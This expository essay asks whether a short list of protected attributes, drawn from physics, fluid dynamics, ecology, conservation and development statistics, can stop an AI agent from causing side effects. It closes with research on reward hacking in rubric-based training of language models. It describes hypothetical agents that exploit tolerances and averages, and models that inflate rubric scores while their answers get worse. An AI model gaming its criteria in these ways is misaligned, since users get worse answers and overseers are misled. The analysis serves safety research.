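Physical limits give some protection. If the lower tap could deliver at most 7 units an hour, the upper tank could not stay below 3 without the lower one falling. Trégouët and Kreiss give an example with two inputs that cannot be negative, where more than one choice of inputs produces a certain output from one starting state, but only one choice does from another. However, they prove that limits can destroy redundancy only when the system spends almost all its time at those limits. An agent that operates well within them can therefore still vary its inputs without changing the output.

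This assumes that the protected attributes stay exactly constant, and allowing them even a small tolerance can do more harm here than in the static case. In the arrangement that passed the strict test, a single tap feeds the upper tank. Suppose both tanks are steady at 10, and the tap delivers 10 units an hour but can deliver anything from 0 to 20. If the lower tank may vary by 0.1 each way, the agent can open and close the tap in a cycle of about 38 minutes and make the upper tank swing by 1 unit each way, because the lower tank responds too slowly to exceed its tolerance. Darouach gives an extreme case of the same arrangement, in which the variation in the measured variable shrinks towards zero while the hidden one keeps swinging by about 2 units each way, though this requires an input that grows without limit.

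The agent cannot use this trick to keep the upper tank low, because a lasting drop would reach the lower tank in full. It can only make the level fluctuate, which might still ruin the tank for anything that lives in it. With regular cycles, the largest swing in the upper tank is the square root of the product of the tolerance and the swing in the tap, so a gauge a hundred times more precise reduces it only tenfold.

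## Whether physical and ecological systems have a small set of controlling variables

The tanks and districts so far had short lists because they were invented with few resources. Real systems don't come with a resource map, but a few also have short lists, which engineers use daily. A litre of water contains about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, yet anyone who knows its temperature and pressure can look up its density, heat capacity and the speed of sound in it.

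### What temperature and pressure fix

The American physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs worked out in the 1870s how many such numbers a substance at equilibrium needs. His *phase rule* concerns *intensive* properties, which don't depend on how much of the substance there is. The number of them that can vary independently is

*F* = *C* − *P* + 2,

where *C* is the number of *components*, meaning chemically independent substances, and *P* is the number of *phases*, meaning uniform portions such as liquid, ice or steam. The rule comes from counting variables and subtracting constraints:

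1. It takes *C* − 1 numbers to describe the composition of one phase, because the fractions add up to one. With *P* phases at a common temperature and pressure, there are *P*(*C* − 1) + 2 variables.
2. At equilibrium, each component has the same *chemical potential*, roughly its tendency to leave a phase, in every phase. This gives *P* − 1 equations per component, or *C*(*P* − 1) in total.
3. Subtracting the equations from the variables leaves *C* − *P* + 2.

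Liquid water has one component and one phase, so *F* is 2. An agent that has to hold temperature and pressure constant cannot change the water's density or any other intensive property. Most other pairs of intensive properties would also work, but density and pressure can fail. Water is densest near 4 °C and has almost the same density at 0 °C as at 8 °C, so an agent that had to preserve only density and pressure could warm the water from 0 °C to 8 °C between checks. This is also why fish stocks did not fix the sea's temperature.

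The list also constrains the agent less when water boils. With two phases present, *F* is 1, so pressure determines temperature and the second entry adds nothing. At 100 °C and one atmosphere, the agent can turn any share of the water into steam without changing either entry.

The rule gives a short list only for substances with few components. Seawater needs a third entry for salinity, and water with fifty independent pollutants needs 52.

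Molecules keep colliding and exchanging energy until the equations in step 2 hold, so a disturbance dies away by itself. This is much stronger evidence than a record of temperature, pressure and density changing together. Physicists can set temperature and pressure to any values, and density follows.

People often care about properties that the rule doesn't cover. An agent that kept a reservoir's surface temperature and pressure constant could still sell half the water. Requiring constant volume too would prevent that, but the agent could still move the water to another valley or make it flow too fast for anyone to swim in.

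The rule also stops applying if an agent keeps the water away from equilibrium. Pure water can stay liquid several degrees below freezing, so a bottle at −5 °C and one atmosphere may contain either liquid or ice. If the agent heats one end of a tank and cools the other, the average temperature can stay the same while conditions at both ends change. The rule also holds only when electric and magnetic fields, gravity and surface area have no effect. Each further way of doing work on a substance, such as magnetising it, adds one entry to the list, so the list an agent needs depends on what the agent can do, as with the two water tanks.

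Li (2026) argues in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* that the physical world can be understood only because its large-scale behaviour depends on few variables. For a moving fluid, however, the number of variables can be enormous.

### How many numbers fix a flow

The velocity of a viscous fluid obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's laws to the fluid's motion. Mathematicians write the flow as a sum of infinitely many *modes*, patterns of motion that range from large swirls to ever finer ones.

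For flow in two dimensions, a finite list is enough. *Navier–Stokes equations on the β-plane* (2018) dates this discovery to fifty years earlier. Ilyin and Titi, in *Sharp estimates for the number of degrees of freedom*, give an exact version. Take two flows in the same region that start differently, and suppose that the forces driving them become equal over time. The first *m* modes are *determining* if, whenever those modes also become equal, the two flows become equal in every other respect. In a square region of side *L* whose opposite edges join up, the first *m* modes are determining if

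*m* + 1 > *G*/π^(3/2), with *G* = *fL*²/*ν*²,

where *f* is the long-run strength of the driving force and *ν* is the viscosity.

The proof separates the difference between the two flows into a coarse part, which vanishes by assumption, and a fine part. The motion of the fluid can add to the fine part, but only at a limited average rate. Viscosity damps it, and damps finer patterns faster. If the coarse part includes enough modes, viscosity removes more than the motion adds, and the fine part shrinks to zero. Ilyin and Titi also prove a version for gauges instead of modes. If the square is divided into *N* equal smaller squares, the velocities at any one point in each determine the flow when *N* is greater than about 4.7*G*.

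The condition on the forces matters because an agent may be applying them. The proof requires the forces to match only in their effect on the fine modes. So if an agent can push only on the large modes, and must keep them on the course they would otherwise have taken, it cannot change the fine modes in the long run. But an agent with small enough paddles can stir the fine modes directly and use other forces to cancel the effect on the large ones.

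Inubushi and Caulfield (2025), in *Dimensional dependence of synchronisation in turbulence*, tested how many of a flow's modes are enough in practice to determine the rest. They simulated a two-dimensional flow in a square, with some drag and a driving force that repeats four times across the square. They continuously copied the flow's large-scale modes into a second simulation, which started with no fine structure and had to compute the rest. The second flow's fine structure converged on the first's when they copied modes down to roughly the scale of the driving force, but not when they stopped at a slightly coarser scale. Because they imposed the large-scale modes on the second flow, the result is evidence that these modes control the fine structure and aren't just correlated with it.

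The successful run copied about 45 of the several thousand numbers in the simulation. For the same force and viscosity, Ilyin and Titi's bound for flow without drag is about 30 million modes. That many modes are enough for every possible flow, but a particular flow may need far fewer. The number needed still grows with the size of the region. *Navier–Stokes equations on the β-plane* notes that merging two similar systems would double the number of determining modes under its bound, as physical intuition suggests.

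In three-dimensional turbulence, far more modes must be copied. Earlier simulations had shown that the copied modes must reach almost down to the *Kolmogorov length*, the scale at which viscosity smooths out the motion. Inubushi and Caulfield compare the way large swirls influence small ones to a game in which children whisper a message along a line. Each swirl mainly shapes swirls a little smaller than itself, and errors grow fastest among the smallest swirls, so information about the largest ones gets garbled on the way down. In two dimensions, large swirls seem to influence much smaller ones directly, though Inubushi and Caulfield describe that explanation as more speculative.

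The usual estimate of the number of degrees of freedom comes from the physicists Landau and Lifshitz. It depends on the *Reynolds number* Re, which is the flow's speed times its size, divided by its viscosity. The largest swirls are about Re^(3/4) times as wide as the smallest, and cubing this for three dimensions gives the estimate, Re^(9/4). A river one metre deep flowing at one metre per second has a Reynolds number of about a million. Its smallest swirls are about 0.03 millimetres across, and the estimate gives 3 × 10¹³ degrees of freedom.

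The estimate leaves out a constant factor. *Chaotic measures as an alternative to spectral measures for analysing turbulent flow* (Ho, Clark and Berera, 2024) reviews simulations that measured the dimension of the set of states a turbulent flow settles into. At a Reynolds number of 212, the dimension was as high as 5,704, whereas the formula without a constant gives about 170,000. The simulations support a growth rate close to the predicted one, so reducing the river's estimate by the same factor would still leave about a trillion degrees of freedom. In two-dimensional flow, the number grows only roughly in proportion to the Reynolds number.

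A list with a trillion entries is finite, but no one could write or check it. People who live by a river care about its level and average speed, not about each swirl. Ho and colleagues point out that turbulent flow looks random but has reproducible statistics. A short list might therefore protect those averages even if no short list could determine the whole flow.

### Three axes of ecosystem function

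Ecologists have also tried to describe ecosystems with a few variables. In *The three major axes of terrestrial ecosystem function*, Migliavacca, Musavi and colleagues (2021) used measurements of carbon dioxide, water vapour and energy passing between land and air at 203 sites, from Arctic wetlands to tropical forests. For each site they calculated twelve functions, such as the highest rate of photosynthesis and the amount of carbon gained per unit of water lost. They applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of the functions that varies most between sites, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

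| Axis | Share of variation | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| First | 39.3% | Maximum productivity |
| Second | 21.4% | How the ecosystem uses water |
| Third | 11.1% | How efficiently it keeps the carbon it takes in |

Together the three axes account for 71.8% of the variation. That is impressive for a summary of the world's ecosystems, but a protected list needs a share close to 100%. If an agent held all three axes fixed and the pattern between sites still applied, 28.2% of the variance would remain. A typical function could then vary by about half its present spread, because the spread is the square root of the variance. Protecting three individual functions could do no better by this measure, and would usually do worse, because each axis is the best available mixture of all twelve functions.

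The pattern might also no longer apply. The axes describe how sites differ from one another, and functions can vary together across sites because something else affects them all. To investigate what drives the axes, Migliavacca and colleagues checked whether the relation between the axes, climate and vegetation stayed the same in different subsets of the data, as a causal relation should. They found evidence that the relation might be causal, with vegetation structure mattering more than climate for the first axis. This makes it more plausible that felling a forest would lower its productivity, but it doesn't show that an agent which kept productivity constant would leave the other functions unchanged.

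The researchers also compared the observations with two leading computer models of the land surface. Both models reproduced the first axis, but they tended to make the functions more tightly correlated than they are in reality. A designer who tested a protected list in one of these models would probably overrate the list.

The result also depends on which functions researchers include. Migliavacca and colleagues note that a full account would need functions such as nutrient cycling and seed dispersal, and their data excluded cropland and included few tropical forests. *A slow-fast trait continuum at the whole community level* analysed 15 functions related to carbon, nitrogen, biomass and decomposition, and the first axis explained only 29% of the variation. *Drivers and Mechanisms of Ecosystem Multifunctionality in Secondary Tropical Forests* modelled 16 functions separately and found that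 they had different drivers. Where soil was more compact, there was more carbon below ground but less water soaked in. If these relations are causal, an agent required to keep soil carbon above a minimum could do so by compacting the soil, which would leave the forest less able to absorb rain.

### Protecting one species to protect others

For decades, conservationists have tried something close to a short protected list by choosing *umbrella species*, whose protection is meant to protect many others that live in the same places. *Assessing Global Efforts in the Selection of Vertebrates as Umbrella Species* (Yang, Price and colleagues, 2023) found 242 articles that together recommended 213 land vertebrates as umbrella species. Most were birds and mammals with large ranges. The median range was about 4.4 million square kilometres, compared with 81,000 for land vertebrates in general. About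 64% of the recommended species are themselves declining, so in many places nobody has yet held the protected attribute steady.

Researchers disagree about how well umbrella species work, partly because they test different things. Micheletti, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling opposite conclusions in umbrella species evaluation*, explain the disagreement over Canada's boreal caribou. One method measures how much species' ranges overlap, and the caribou's range overlaps with those of 90% of boreal mammals and birds. Another compares a plan that protects caribou with one that doesn't, which favours any species that needs a lot of land. Because governments usually protect a limited area, Micheletti and colleagues prefer to compare the best caribou habitat with an equal area chosen at random. By that test, prioritising caribou habitat was better than random selection for fewer than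 20% of 71 landbird species.

The same problem affects the greater sage-grouse, a North American bird that is the most studied umbrella species. In *Different Data for Different Goals*, plans for sage-grouse protected other species better than plans for any of the alternatives did, largely because the sage-grouse targets covered more land. The larger area was an artefact of the type of data used to set the targets.

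Species that share land can also need different things from it. *Beyond overlap* (Carlisle, 2024) found that the places where songbird nests survived best were unrelated to the best places for sage-grouse nests. Managers sometimes mow sagebrush to improve it for sage-grouse, but a field study found no nests of two other sagebrush birds, Brewer's sparrow and the sage thrasher, on the mown ground afterwards. In the resource map, tall sagebrush would have a positive entry in the songbirds' rows and, at least in some places, a negative one in the sage-grouse row. Requiring a minimum number of sage-grouse would then allow, or even encourage, the loss of the songbirds.

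Ward, Rhodes and colleagues (2019), in *Use of surrogate species to cost-effectively prioritize conservation actions*, built these differences into a model of Australia's 1,777 threatened land species. They recorded each species' range and the threats it faced, such as fire, foxes or grazing. In the model, managing a threat for one species helped another only where their ranges overlapped and the other faced the same threat. The government had chosen 73 priority species, partly for their value as umbrellas. Managing every threat to them would cost about A$550 million a year and benefit 6% of the threatened land species. A list the model chose would benefit 46% for the same money.

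That improvement shows how much the choice of entries matters, but most of it didn't come from umbrellas. Of the 816 species that benefited, Ward and colleagues classed 608 as cheap to help but of no benefit to any other species. Only 208, or about 12% of the total, gained from work done for another species. In terms of the resource map, many threatened species seem to have their own needs, like the old town with its special stonework. The figures come from a model that assumes managing part of a species' range brings a proportional benefit, so real results could be better or worse.

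### What happened around the giant panda

Studies of range overlap and model plans predict what protecting an umbrella species would do for others. With the giant panda, researchers could look at what happened to other species when the protected one recovered. According to The Conversation's *Giant panda conservation is failing to revive the wider ecosystem*, China has created 67 panda reserves, and the number of wild pandas rose from about 1,000 in the late 1970s to 1,864 in the most recent census the article cites. The panda is an excellent umbrella by the overlap test, since Ward and colleagues cite the reserve network as including the ranges of all but one of the vertebrates found only in central China.

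Sheng Li and collaborators examined four large carnivores in the same region. Faunalytics' *Success For One Does Not Equal Success For All* describes the design. The researchers took surveys of 73 protected areas from the 1950s to the 1970s and compared them with pictures from automatic cameras at 7,830 stations between 2008 and 2018. Peking University's *Retreat of large carnivores in the giant panda distribution range* (2020) gives the losses since the 1960s:

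| Species | Loss of range within the protected areas |
|---|---|
| Dhole (an Asian wild dog) | 95% |
| Leopard | 81% |
| Wolf | 77% |
| Snow leopard | 38% |

The comparison cannot show whether the reserves helped the carnivores, because nobody knows how the carnivores would have fared without the reserves. Interviews with villagers and park staff suggest that most of the declines happened in the 1990s, and some reserves may have been created too late. The old surveys also used different methods from the camera surveys. But pandas did well while dholes almost vanished from the same mountains, and one clear exception is enough to refute the claim that protecting pandas guarantees the protection of other species. Pandas live on bamboo and the carnivores need prey, so keeping the bamboo forest intact left much of what the carnivores depend on unprotected.

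Some evidence supports the use of umbrella species. *Single species conservation as an umbrella for management of landscape threats* cites a global meta-analysis by Branton and Richardson, which found that other species were more abundant where umbrella species were present. This could mean that protecting an umbrella species helps the others, but good habitat would produce the same pattern on its own. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change how they protect the umbrella species in some places and not others, then count the other species in both.

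Even a successful trial of that kind would test only one way of protecting a species. In Ward and colleagues' model, the most useful umbrella species is the Australasian bittern, a wading bird. Managing all seven of its threats, including pollution, feral cats and salty water, would help 15 other threatened species for about A$2.3 million a year. Those species benefit because managers deal with the threats, not because there are more bitterns. An agent told only to keep up the number of bitterns could breed them in captivity and let the wetlands dry out. Entries for the wetlands' salinity, pollution and cat numbers would do more for the other 15 species, but the designers would first have to find out what those species need.

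## Whether social statistics reveal a small set of underlying resources

Statistical agencies record hundreds of attributes of each country, from vaccination rates to tariffs, and many of them rise and fall together. Countries with high incomes tend to have high life expectancy, good roads and literate adults. If this happens because all these attributes depend on a few shared resources, protecting a few attributes could protect hundreds of others.

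### Five dimensions of development

Kraemer, Reichstein and colleagues (2020), in *The Low Dimensionality of Development*, looked for the smallest number of dimensions that could summarise the World Bank's World Development Indicators, which cover 1,549 variables for 217 countries. Many values are missing, especially for poorer countries, so they picked 1,000 overlapping subsets with few gaps. Together these contain 621 indicators for 182 countries between 1990 and 2016. They filled the remaining gaps with a model that treats the indicators as combinations of 20 underlying quantities, which may make the data look a little simpler than they are.

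Each country in each year is a point in a space with one axis per indicator. Principal component analysis, which ecologists used to find three axes of ecosystem function, fits flat surfaces to such points, but the path of development is curved. As the poorest countries develop, maternal mortality drops steeply while income hardly changes. Later, mortality is close to zero and cannot fall much further, and income climbs quickly. Kraemer and colleagues therefore used a version of *Isomap*, a method that can follow curves:

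1. Link each point to its nearest neighbours, meaning the countries and years with the most similar indicators.
2. Measure the distance between any two points along these links, as a driver measures distance along a winding road.
3. Place the points in a space with few dimensions, so that the straight-line distances there match the distances along the links as closely as possible.

Five dimensions were enough to account for about 90% of the variance.

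| Dimension | Share of variance | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| First | 74% | Education, health, income, infrastructure, trade, pollution |
| Second | 9.9% | Ratio of women to men, women's employment, energy production |
| Third | 1.9% | Employment and unemployment |
| Fourth | 2.4% | Homicide, methane emissions, food exports |
| Fifth | 1.8% | Carbon emissions relative to GDP, tourism, industrial value added |

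By the same measure, the Human Development Index, which the United Nations calculates from life expectancy, education and income, captures 34%. Principal component analysis needs 12 dimensions to reach 90%.

"Variance" is used unusually here to mean the squared correlation between the distances in step 3 and the distances in the original data. A high figure means that countries with very different indicators end up far apart on the map, but it doesn't mean that a country's five coordinates can predict each of its 621 indicators to within 10%.

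Even if every country lay exactly on one curve, a designer would need to protect more than one attribute to keep a country in its place on the curve. In a poor country, an agent that had to keep income within a few dollars of its current level could let maternal mortality rise a long way, because income barely changes along that part of the curve. In a rich country, an agent that had to keep maternal mortality steady could let income fall by half.

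### A single scale for past societies

Historical societies seem to vary along even fewer dimensions. In *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) used Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological knowledge, to code 51 variables for 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They combined the variables into nine characteristics. Four describe scale (population, territory, the size of the largest city and the number of levels in the hierarchy), and the others are government, infrastructure, writing, specialised texts and money. The first principal component explained 77.2% of the variance, and all nine characteristics contributed to it about equally. The researchers had expected two dimensions, one for scale and one for everything else.

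They also ran a test that resembles the span test. They set aside one part of the world at a time and used data from the rest to learn how to predict each characteristic from the other eight. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. The overall scores ranged from 0.84 for population down to 0.53 for government and for money, so the relationships carry over from one continent to another. But a score of 0.53 leaves 47% of the squared error from guessing the average, so the ninth characteristic might still vary a lot when the other eight are fixed.

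Tosh, Ferguson and Seoighe (2018) disputed the conclusion in *History by the numbers?*, proposing population density as a further dimension. They also questioned how the researchers had filled in missing values, about 3,700 out of 21,000. Currie, Turchin and colleagues answered in *Reply to Tosh et al* that density is hard to interpret in a large state, where most people live in a few cities, and that their results hold under different treatments of the missing values.

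Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, accepted the calculation but questioned how much it explains. The 414 data points come from only 285 distinct societies, some of which appear in several centuries. Anybody would also expect the nine characteristics to grow together. Although the second component accounts for only 6% of the variance, it has a clear pattern in which societies tend to grow in scale first, then improve their writing and money, and then grow in scale again.

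Shin and colleagues illustrate the problem with points on a wave, where *x* runs from −7 to 7 and *y* = sin 2*x*. The first component explains 98% of the variance and is almost the same as *x*. That share would be about as high if *y* were random noise of the same size, so we can't tell from it whether fixing *x* would also fix *y*.

Later work partly supports the original picture. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, grouped 271 societies from an improved version of the data and found two broad types, with five smaller groups inside them. This confirmation is weak because it relies on the same databank. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative history, found eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which also rely on that databank.

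### Countries that don't form a ranking

Sumner and Tezanos Vázquez (2014), in *How Has the Developing World Changed since the Late 1990s?*, reached a very different conclusion about modern countries. They chose 11 indicators to represent four ideas of development: a modern economy, human welfare, good government and a sustainable environment. They then sorted about 100 developing countries into groups by repeatedly merging the most similar ones, and settled on five groups. These are some of the averages for 2005–2010:

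| Group | People on under $2 a day | Inequality (Gini index, 0 to 100) | Democracy (−10 to 10) | CO₂ per person (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 42 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 54% | 41 | −3.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 25% | 44 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 9% | 36 | −4.1 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 46 | 8.4 | 4.1 |

No group of countries has the best or worst figures on everything, so Sumner and Tezanos Vázquez reject the idea of a single scale from low to high development. Groups 4 and 5 have almost the same poverty rate, but group 5 is far more democratic and far less equal. About a third of the countries changed groups between the late 1990s and the late 2000s. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) likewise puts democracy, inequality and income on separate axes.

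Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of data. Sumner and Tezanos Vázquez picked indicators to represent different ideas and checked that no two were near-duplicates, whereas the Seshat characteristics all describe growth. Sumner and Tezanos Vázquez also left out rich countries, which tends to weaken correlations because countries within a narrower range of income differ less in whatever depends on income. Their groups are somewhat fragile, since changing the clustering method or distance measure moved 14 to 17 of the 101 countries. But the contrast between groups 4 and 5 is too large to result from the method alone.

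### Why a perfect-looking correlation may protect nothing

Suppose a thousand towns each have a school and a clinic. Across towns, the scores for each service average 100 points with a standard deviation of 20, and the correlation between the two is 0.99. In a principal component analysis, the sum of the two scores accounts for 99.5% of the variation and the difference accounts for 0.5%. Among towns whose schools score 100, clinic scores have a standard deviation of only about 3. A reader might naturally conclude that protecting the school also protects the clinic.

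Two different resource maps could produce these records. In one, the school and the clinic both depend only on the town's power supply, and only scoring errors keep the correlation below 1. An agent that keeps the school at 100 then cannot harm the clinic. In the other, each service depends on its own share of a town grant, and councils have always split the grant almost evenly. The rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have rank two. An agent that splits the grant unevenly can keep the school at 100 and close the clinic. That would put the clinic about 35 standard deviations below what the records predict for a town whose school scores 100.

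The records mix two things together: how attributes depend on resources, and how people have moved those resources in the past. Let the matrix Σ hold the variances and covariances of the resources across the towns. The attributes' variances and covariances are then

*A*Σ*A*ᵀ,

where *A* is the resource map and *A*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. The number of dimensions in the records is the rank of this product, while the length of a sufficient list depends on the rank of *A* alone. If everyone has always moved resources in the same few directions, Σ has low rank, and so does the product, whatever *A* is.

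The rank of the product can be lower than the rank of *A* but never higher. So if the records have many dimensions, the protected list has to be long, unless measurement error accounts for them, but a short list may not be enough even if the records have few. The contrast between groups 4 and 5 is therefore stronger evidence against a short list than the 77.2% from Seshat is for one.

Kraemer and colleagues' analysis shows which combinations of indicators have occurred, though they suggest it shows which are possible. Similarly, Shin and colleagues find no small societies with sophisticated information processing in the Seshat data, and infer that such societies could not exist. But the Seshat records stop just before each region industrialised. Iceland today has fewer than half a million people and keeps better records than any ancient empire did. The gap existed when societies relied on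 parchment and couriers, but new technology filled it, and a capable agent is likely to introduce more.

Seshat also contains a few societies in which attributes that usually occur together did not. The Inca ran an empire using knotted cords instead of written texts, which gives them a very low score on Shin and colleagues' second component. Turchin and colleagues note that people in central Italy kept writing and coins after Rome fell, even though the states they lived in had shrunk. Scale and writing usually rise together, but scale can fall while writing survives, and a designer worried about losses should care more about how attributes behave during declines.

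### What a share of variance leaves out

The share of variance that a few dimensions explain also depends on which indicators an agency chooses to measure. Suppose people care about three unrelated attributes, and the agency publishes 18 near-copies of the first and one indicator for each of the others. With all 20 indicators on the same scale, one dimension explains about 90% of the variance, but a list sufficient to protect all three attributes still needs three entries.

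The World Bank's data have some of this lopsidedness. Of the 621 indicators that Kraemer and colleagues used, 123 concern health and 103 concern business and trade. Because of gaps in the records, they could use only one of the 21 gender indicators and none of the 24 on poverty. Neither inequality within countries nor the environment appeared among their five dimensions, and they attribute the absence of an environmental dimension to a lack of environmental data. *Global Ease of Living Index* (2025) included indicators of environmental sustainability in a similar analysis, and these indicators formed a separate factor. *Inequality traps detected in sustainable development goals data* (2025) started with 403 World Bank indicators but kept only nine after choosing a few development goals and dropping the indicators with too many missing values.

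Even by the ordinary definition of variance, an unexplained tenth of the variance in 621 indicators is a lot, as much as 62 indicators would contribute if they were unrelated to the five dimensions. A small unexplained share also doesn't limit the harm an agent can do, because the possible loss depends on how far the agent can move as well as on the length of the remainder.

Variance also doesn't measure how much people care about an attribute. Most people would rank the murder rate high among things to protect, but it belongs mainly to Kraemer and colleagues' fourth dimension, which accounts for 2.4% of the variance. An agent that held only the first dimension fixed could let murders rise. Some of the most valuable attributes hardly vary. The air is about 21% oxygen in every country, so oxygen would explain none of the differences between countries, and no development index includes it.

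National averages also hide what happens to small groups. Suppose 90% of a country's children attend school, and an agent must keep that figure level. It could close every school that serves a minority making up 5% of the children, and keep the average at 90% by raising attendance among the rest from 90% to 94.7%. Protecting an average, like protecting a budget's total, fixes only one weighted sum. Kraemer and colleagues point out that even a large hurricane in Florida would barely affect the path of the United States through their five dimensions.

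### What common causes can and cannot guarantee

The correlations still have causes. People with more money buy more food, and a government with a larger tax base can build more clinics. *Economic growth is enough and only economic growth is enough* (Pritchett and Lewis, 2022) finds that any plausible general measure of the basics of material wellbeing is strongly related to GDP per person, which accounts for nearly all of the variation between countries. *National Development Delivers* (Pritchett, 2021) makes a similar claim for national development, which includes a productive economy, a capable state and equal treatment of citizens. It claims that no country with low national development has high wellbeing, and that high national development has always been enough to produce it.

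This is better evidence than a correlation across a thousand similar towns, because the countries had rulers with very different aims. If it were easy to run a prosperous country with a starving population, some ruler would probably have done it. But rulers usually need healthy workers and some public support. An agent told to hold GDP steady while it pursues another goal might need neither, especially if machines could do the work.

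The link with income also weakens as countries get richer. Devpolicy's *Fewer adjectives, more focus on economic growth for development* (2022) plots GDP per person against a measure of nutrition, medical care, sanitation, shelter and safety. Every country in the poorest fifth does very badly on these basics, but in countries such as Britain and Australia further growth is unlikely to make much difference. If so, the basics stay high there mostly because of things other than the last few thousand dollars of income, and protecting GDP would not necessarily protect those things.

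Experiments can show the effects of income itself. In *Unconditional Cash Transfers*, Crosta, Karlan and colleagues (2024) combined 115 studies of 72 programmes that gave people money without conditions. On average, the money improved 10 of 13 outcomes, including food consumption, school enrolment, psychological wellbeing and children's height for their age. In an earlier version, they reported that the likely effects on the other three were mostly positive but could be zero.

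These trials show that the income column of the resource map has nonzero entries in many rows. A designer therefore has good reason to put household income on the list, since an agent that had to maintain it could not harm those ten outcomes by making people poorer. But the trials don't show that the other columns are empty. Children's height also depends on clean water, and an agent could keep every family's income steady while polluting the wells.

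To find out whether the other columns matter, researchers would have to try to change one attribute while holding fixed the attributes that usually change with it. They could pick some of the thousand towns at random and give them extra money to spend only on the clinic. If clinics improved and schools stayed the same, the two services would have separate resources, and protecting the school would not protect the clinic. The trial need not harm anyone, because in a linear map an agent could make clinics worse by reversing whatever change improved them.

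If researchers tried many ways to improve clinics without also improving schools and always failed, the case that both depend on a shared resource would be much stronger. One failed attempt would be weak evidence, since the project might have had too little money or spent it badly. The most convincing trials would offer several skilled teams a large reward for improving one service without the other by any legal means, because that is closer to the pressure an agent would put on the list.

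## What happens when language models are trained against a list of criteria

Training a language model against a list of criteria resembles the contest just described. The training pushes the model hard to do well on those criteria, and researchers can then check what happened to qualities the list left out.

### How the training works and what it can test

The method is *rubric-based reinforcement learning*, where a rubric is a list of criteria for answers to one question. It has four steps:

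1. The model in training writes several answers to a question, often 8 or 16.
2. A second language model, the *judge*, decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
3. The reward for an answer is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.
4. The training algorithm makes answers that beat the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

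*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example in which someone has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The list has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Giving concrete warning signs is worth 10 and not committing to a single diagnosis is worth 9, so an answer that did only these two things would score 19/233, or about 0.08.

The criteria here are goals, not protected attributes, which limits what the experiments can show about protected lists. Training rewards the total, so the model can fail one criterion if it gains more from another. Suppose the model does better on the criteria while its answers become less concise. If the resource map is roughly linear, conciseness can't be a weighted sum of the criteria with no negative weights, so floors under the criteria wouldn't protect it. Holding the criteria at exact values might still protect it. If answers become less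 concise only because they cover more, fixing how much they cover would also fix their conciseness. A fall in an omitted quality is therefore good evidence that floors wouldn't protect it, but doesn't show that the list fails the rank test.

### Errors by the judge and gaps in the list

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions. They ran the training twice for each subject, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three still stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results but were not used in training.

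A bad answer can earn a high reward because the judge wrongly marks criteria as met, or because the list omits what is wrong with the answer. Only the second problem is relevant to the spanning condition, because it would remain even if the judge made no mistakes.

To measure the training judge's errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three other judges mark the same answers against the same criteria. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel judges rejected. For medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak training judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

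To find gaps in the list, the researchers had the same panel compare answers from before and after training with the strong judge, once using the criteria and once without them. Both comparisons had a clear winner on 432 of 500 medical questions. Of those 432, the panel preferred the trained model on 373 when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model on 355 when it didn't.

The panel also rated the answers on a seven-point scale without seeing the criteria. The last column gives the same model's results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI that the model hadn't trained on.

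| Quality | Change on the 500 questions | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

This may be because criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is much easier to list what an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of the "contain something" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Answers that met more of these criteria also made more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false was no higher. In the resource map,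 length would have positive entries in the rows of many criteria and a negative entry in the row for conciseness.

Answers also did worse on some of the listed criteria. On criteria that forbid something, the share met fell from 59.4% before training to 53.0% afterwards. These criteria carried only 5% of the weight, so the model could easily make up the loss with gains on other criteria. An agent that had to protect every item on its list could not do this.

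The panel consists of language models that were told, for the comparison without criteria, to rate conciseness and watch for false claims. A reader who wanted thorough answers might have been more forgiving, but all three models agreed on the direction of the main changes. Overall quality on medical questions fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge, but by only 0.95 with the strong one. The strong judge still made errors, so some of the remaining loss may be due to those errors rather than to gaps in the list.

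### When coverage rises and the advice gets worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests a trained model on criteria left out of its training. Its main experiment trained Qwen3-4B, another small Alibaba model, on medical questions and then scored it on HealthBench. The *coverage* score uses criteria specific to each question, like those in training, while the *appropriateness* score uses criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A model twice the size fell from 62.5 to 29.5 on appropriateness.

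One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that message, one of which was not to bury an emergency referral in a long answer.

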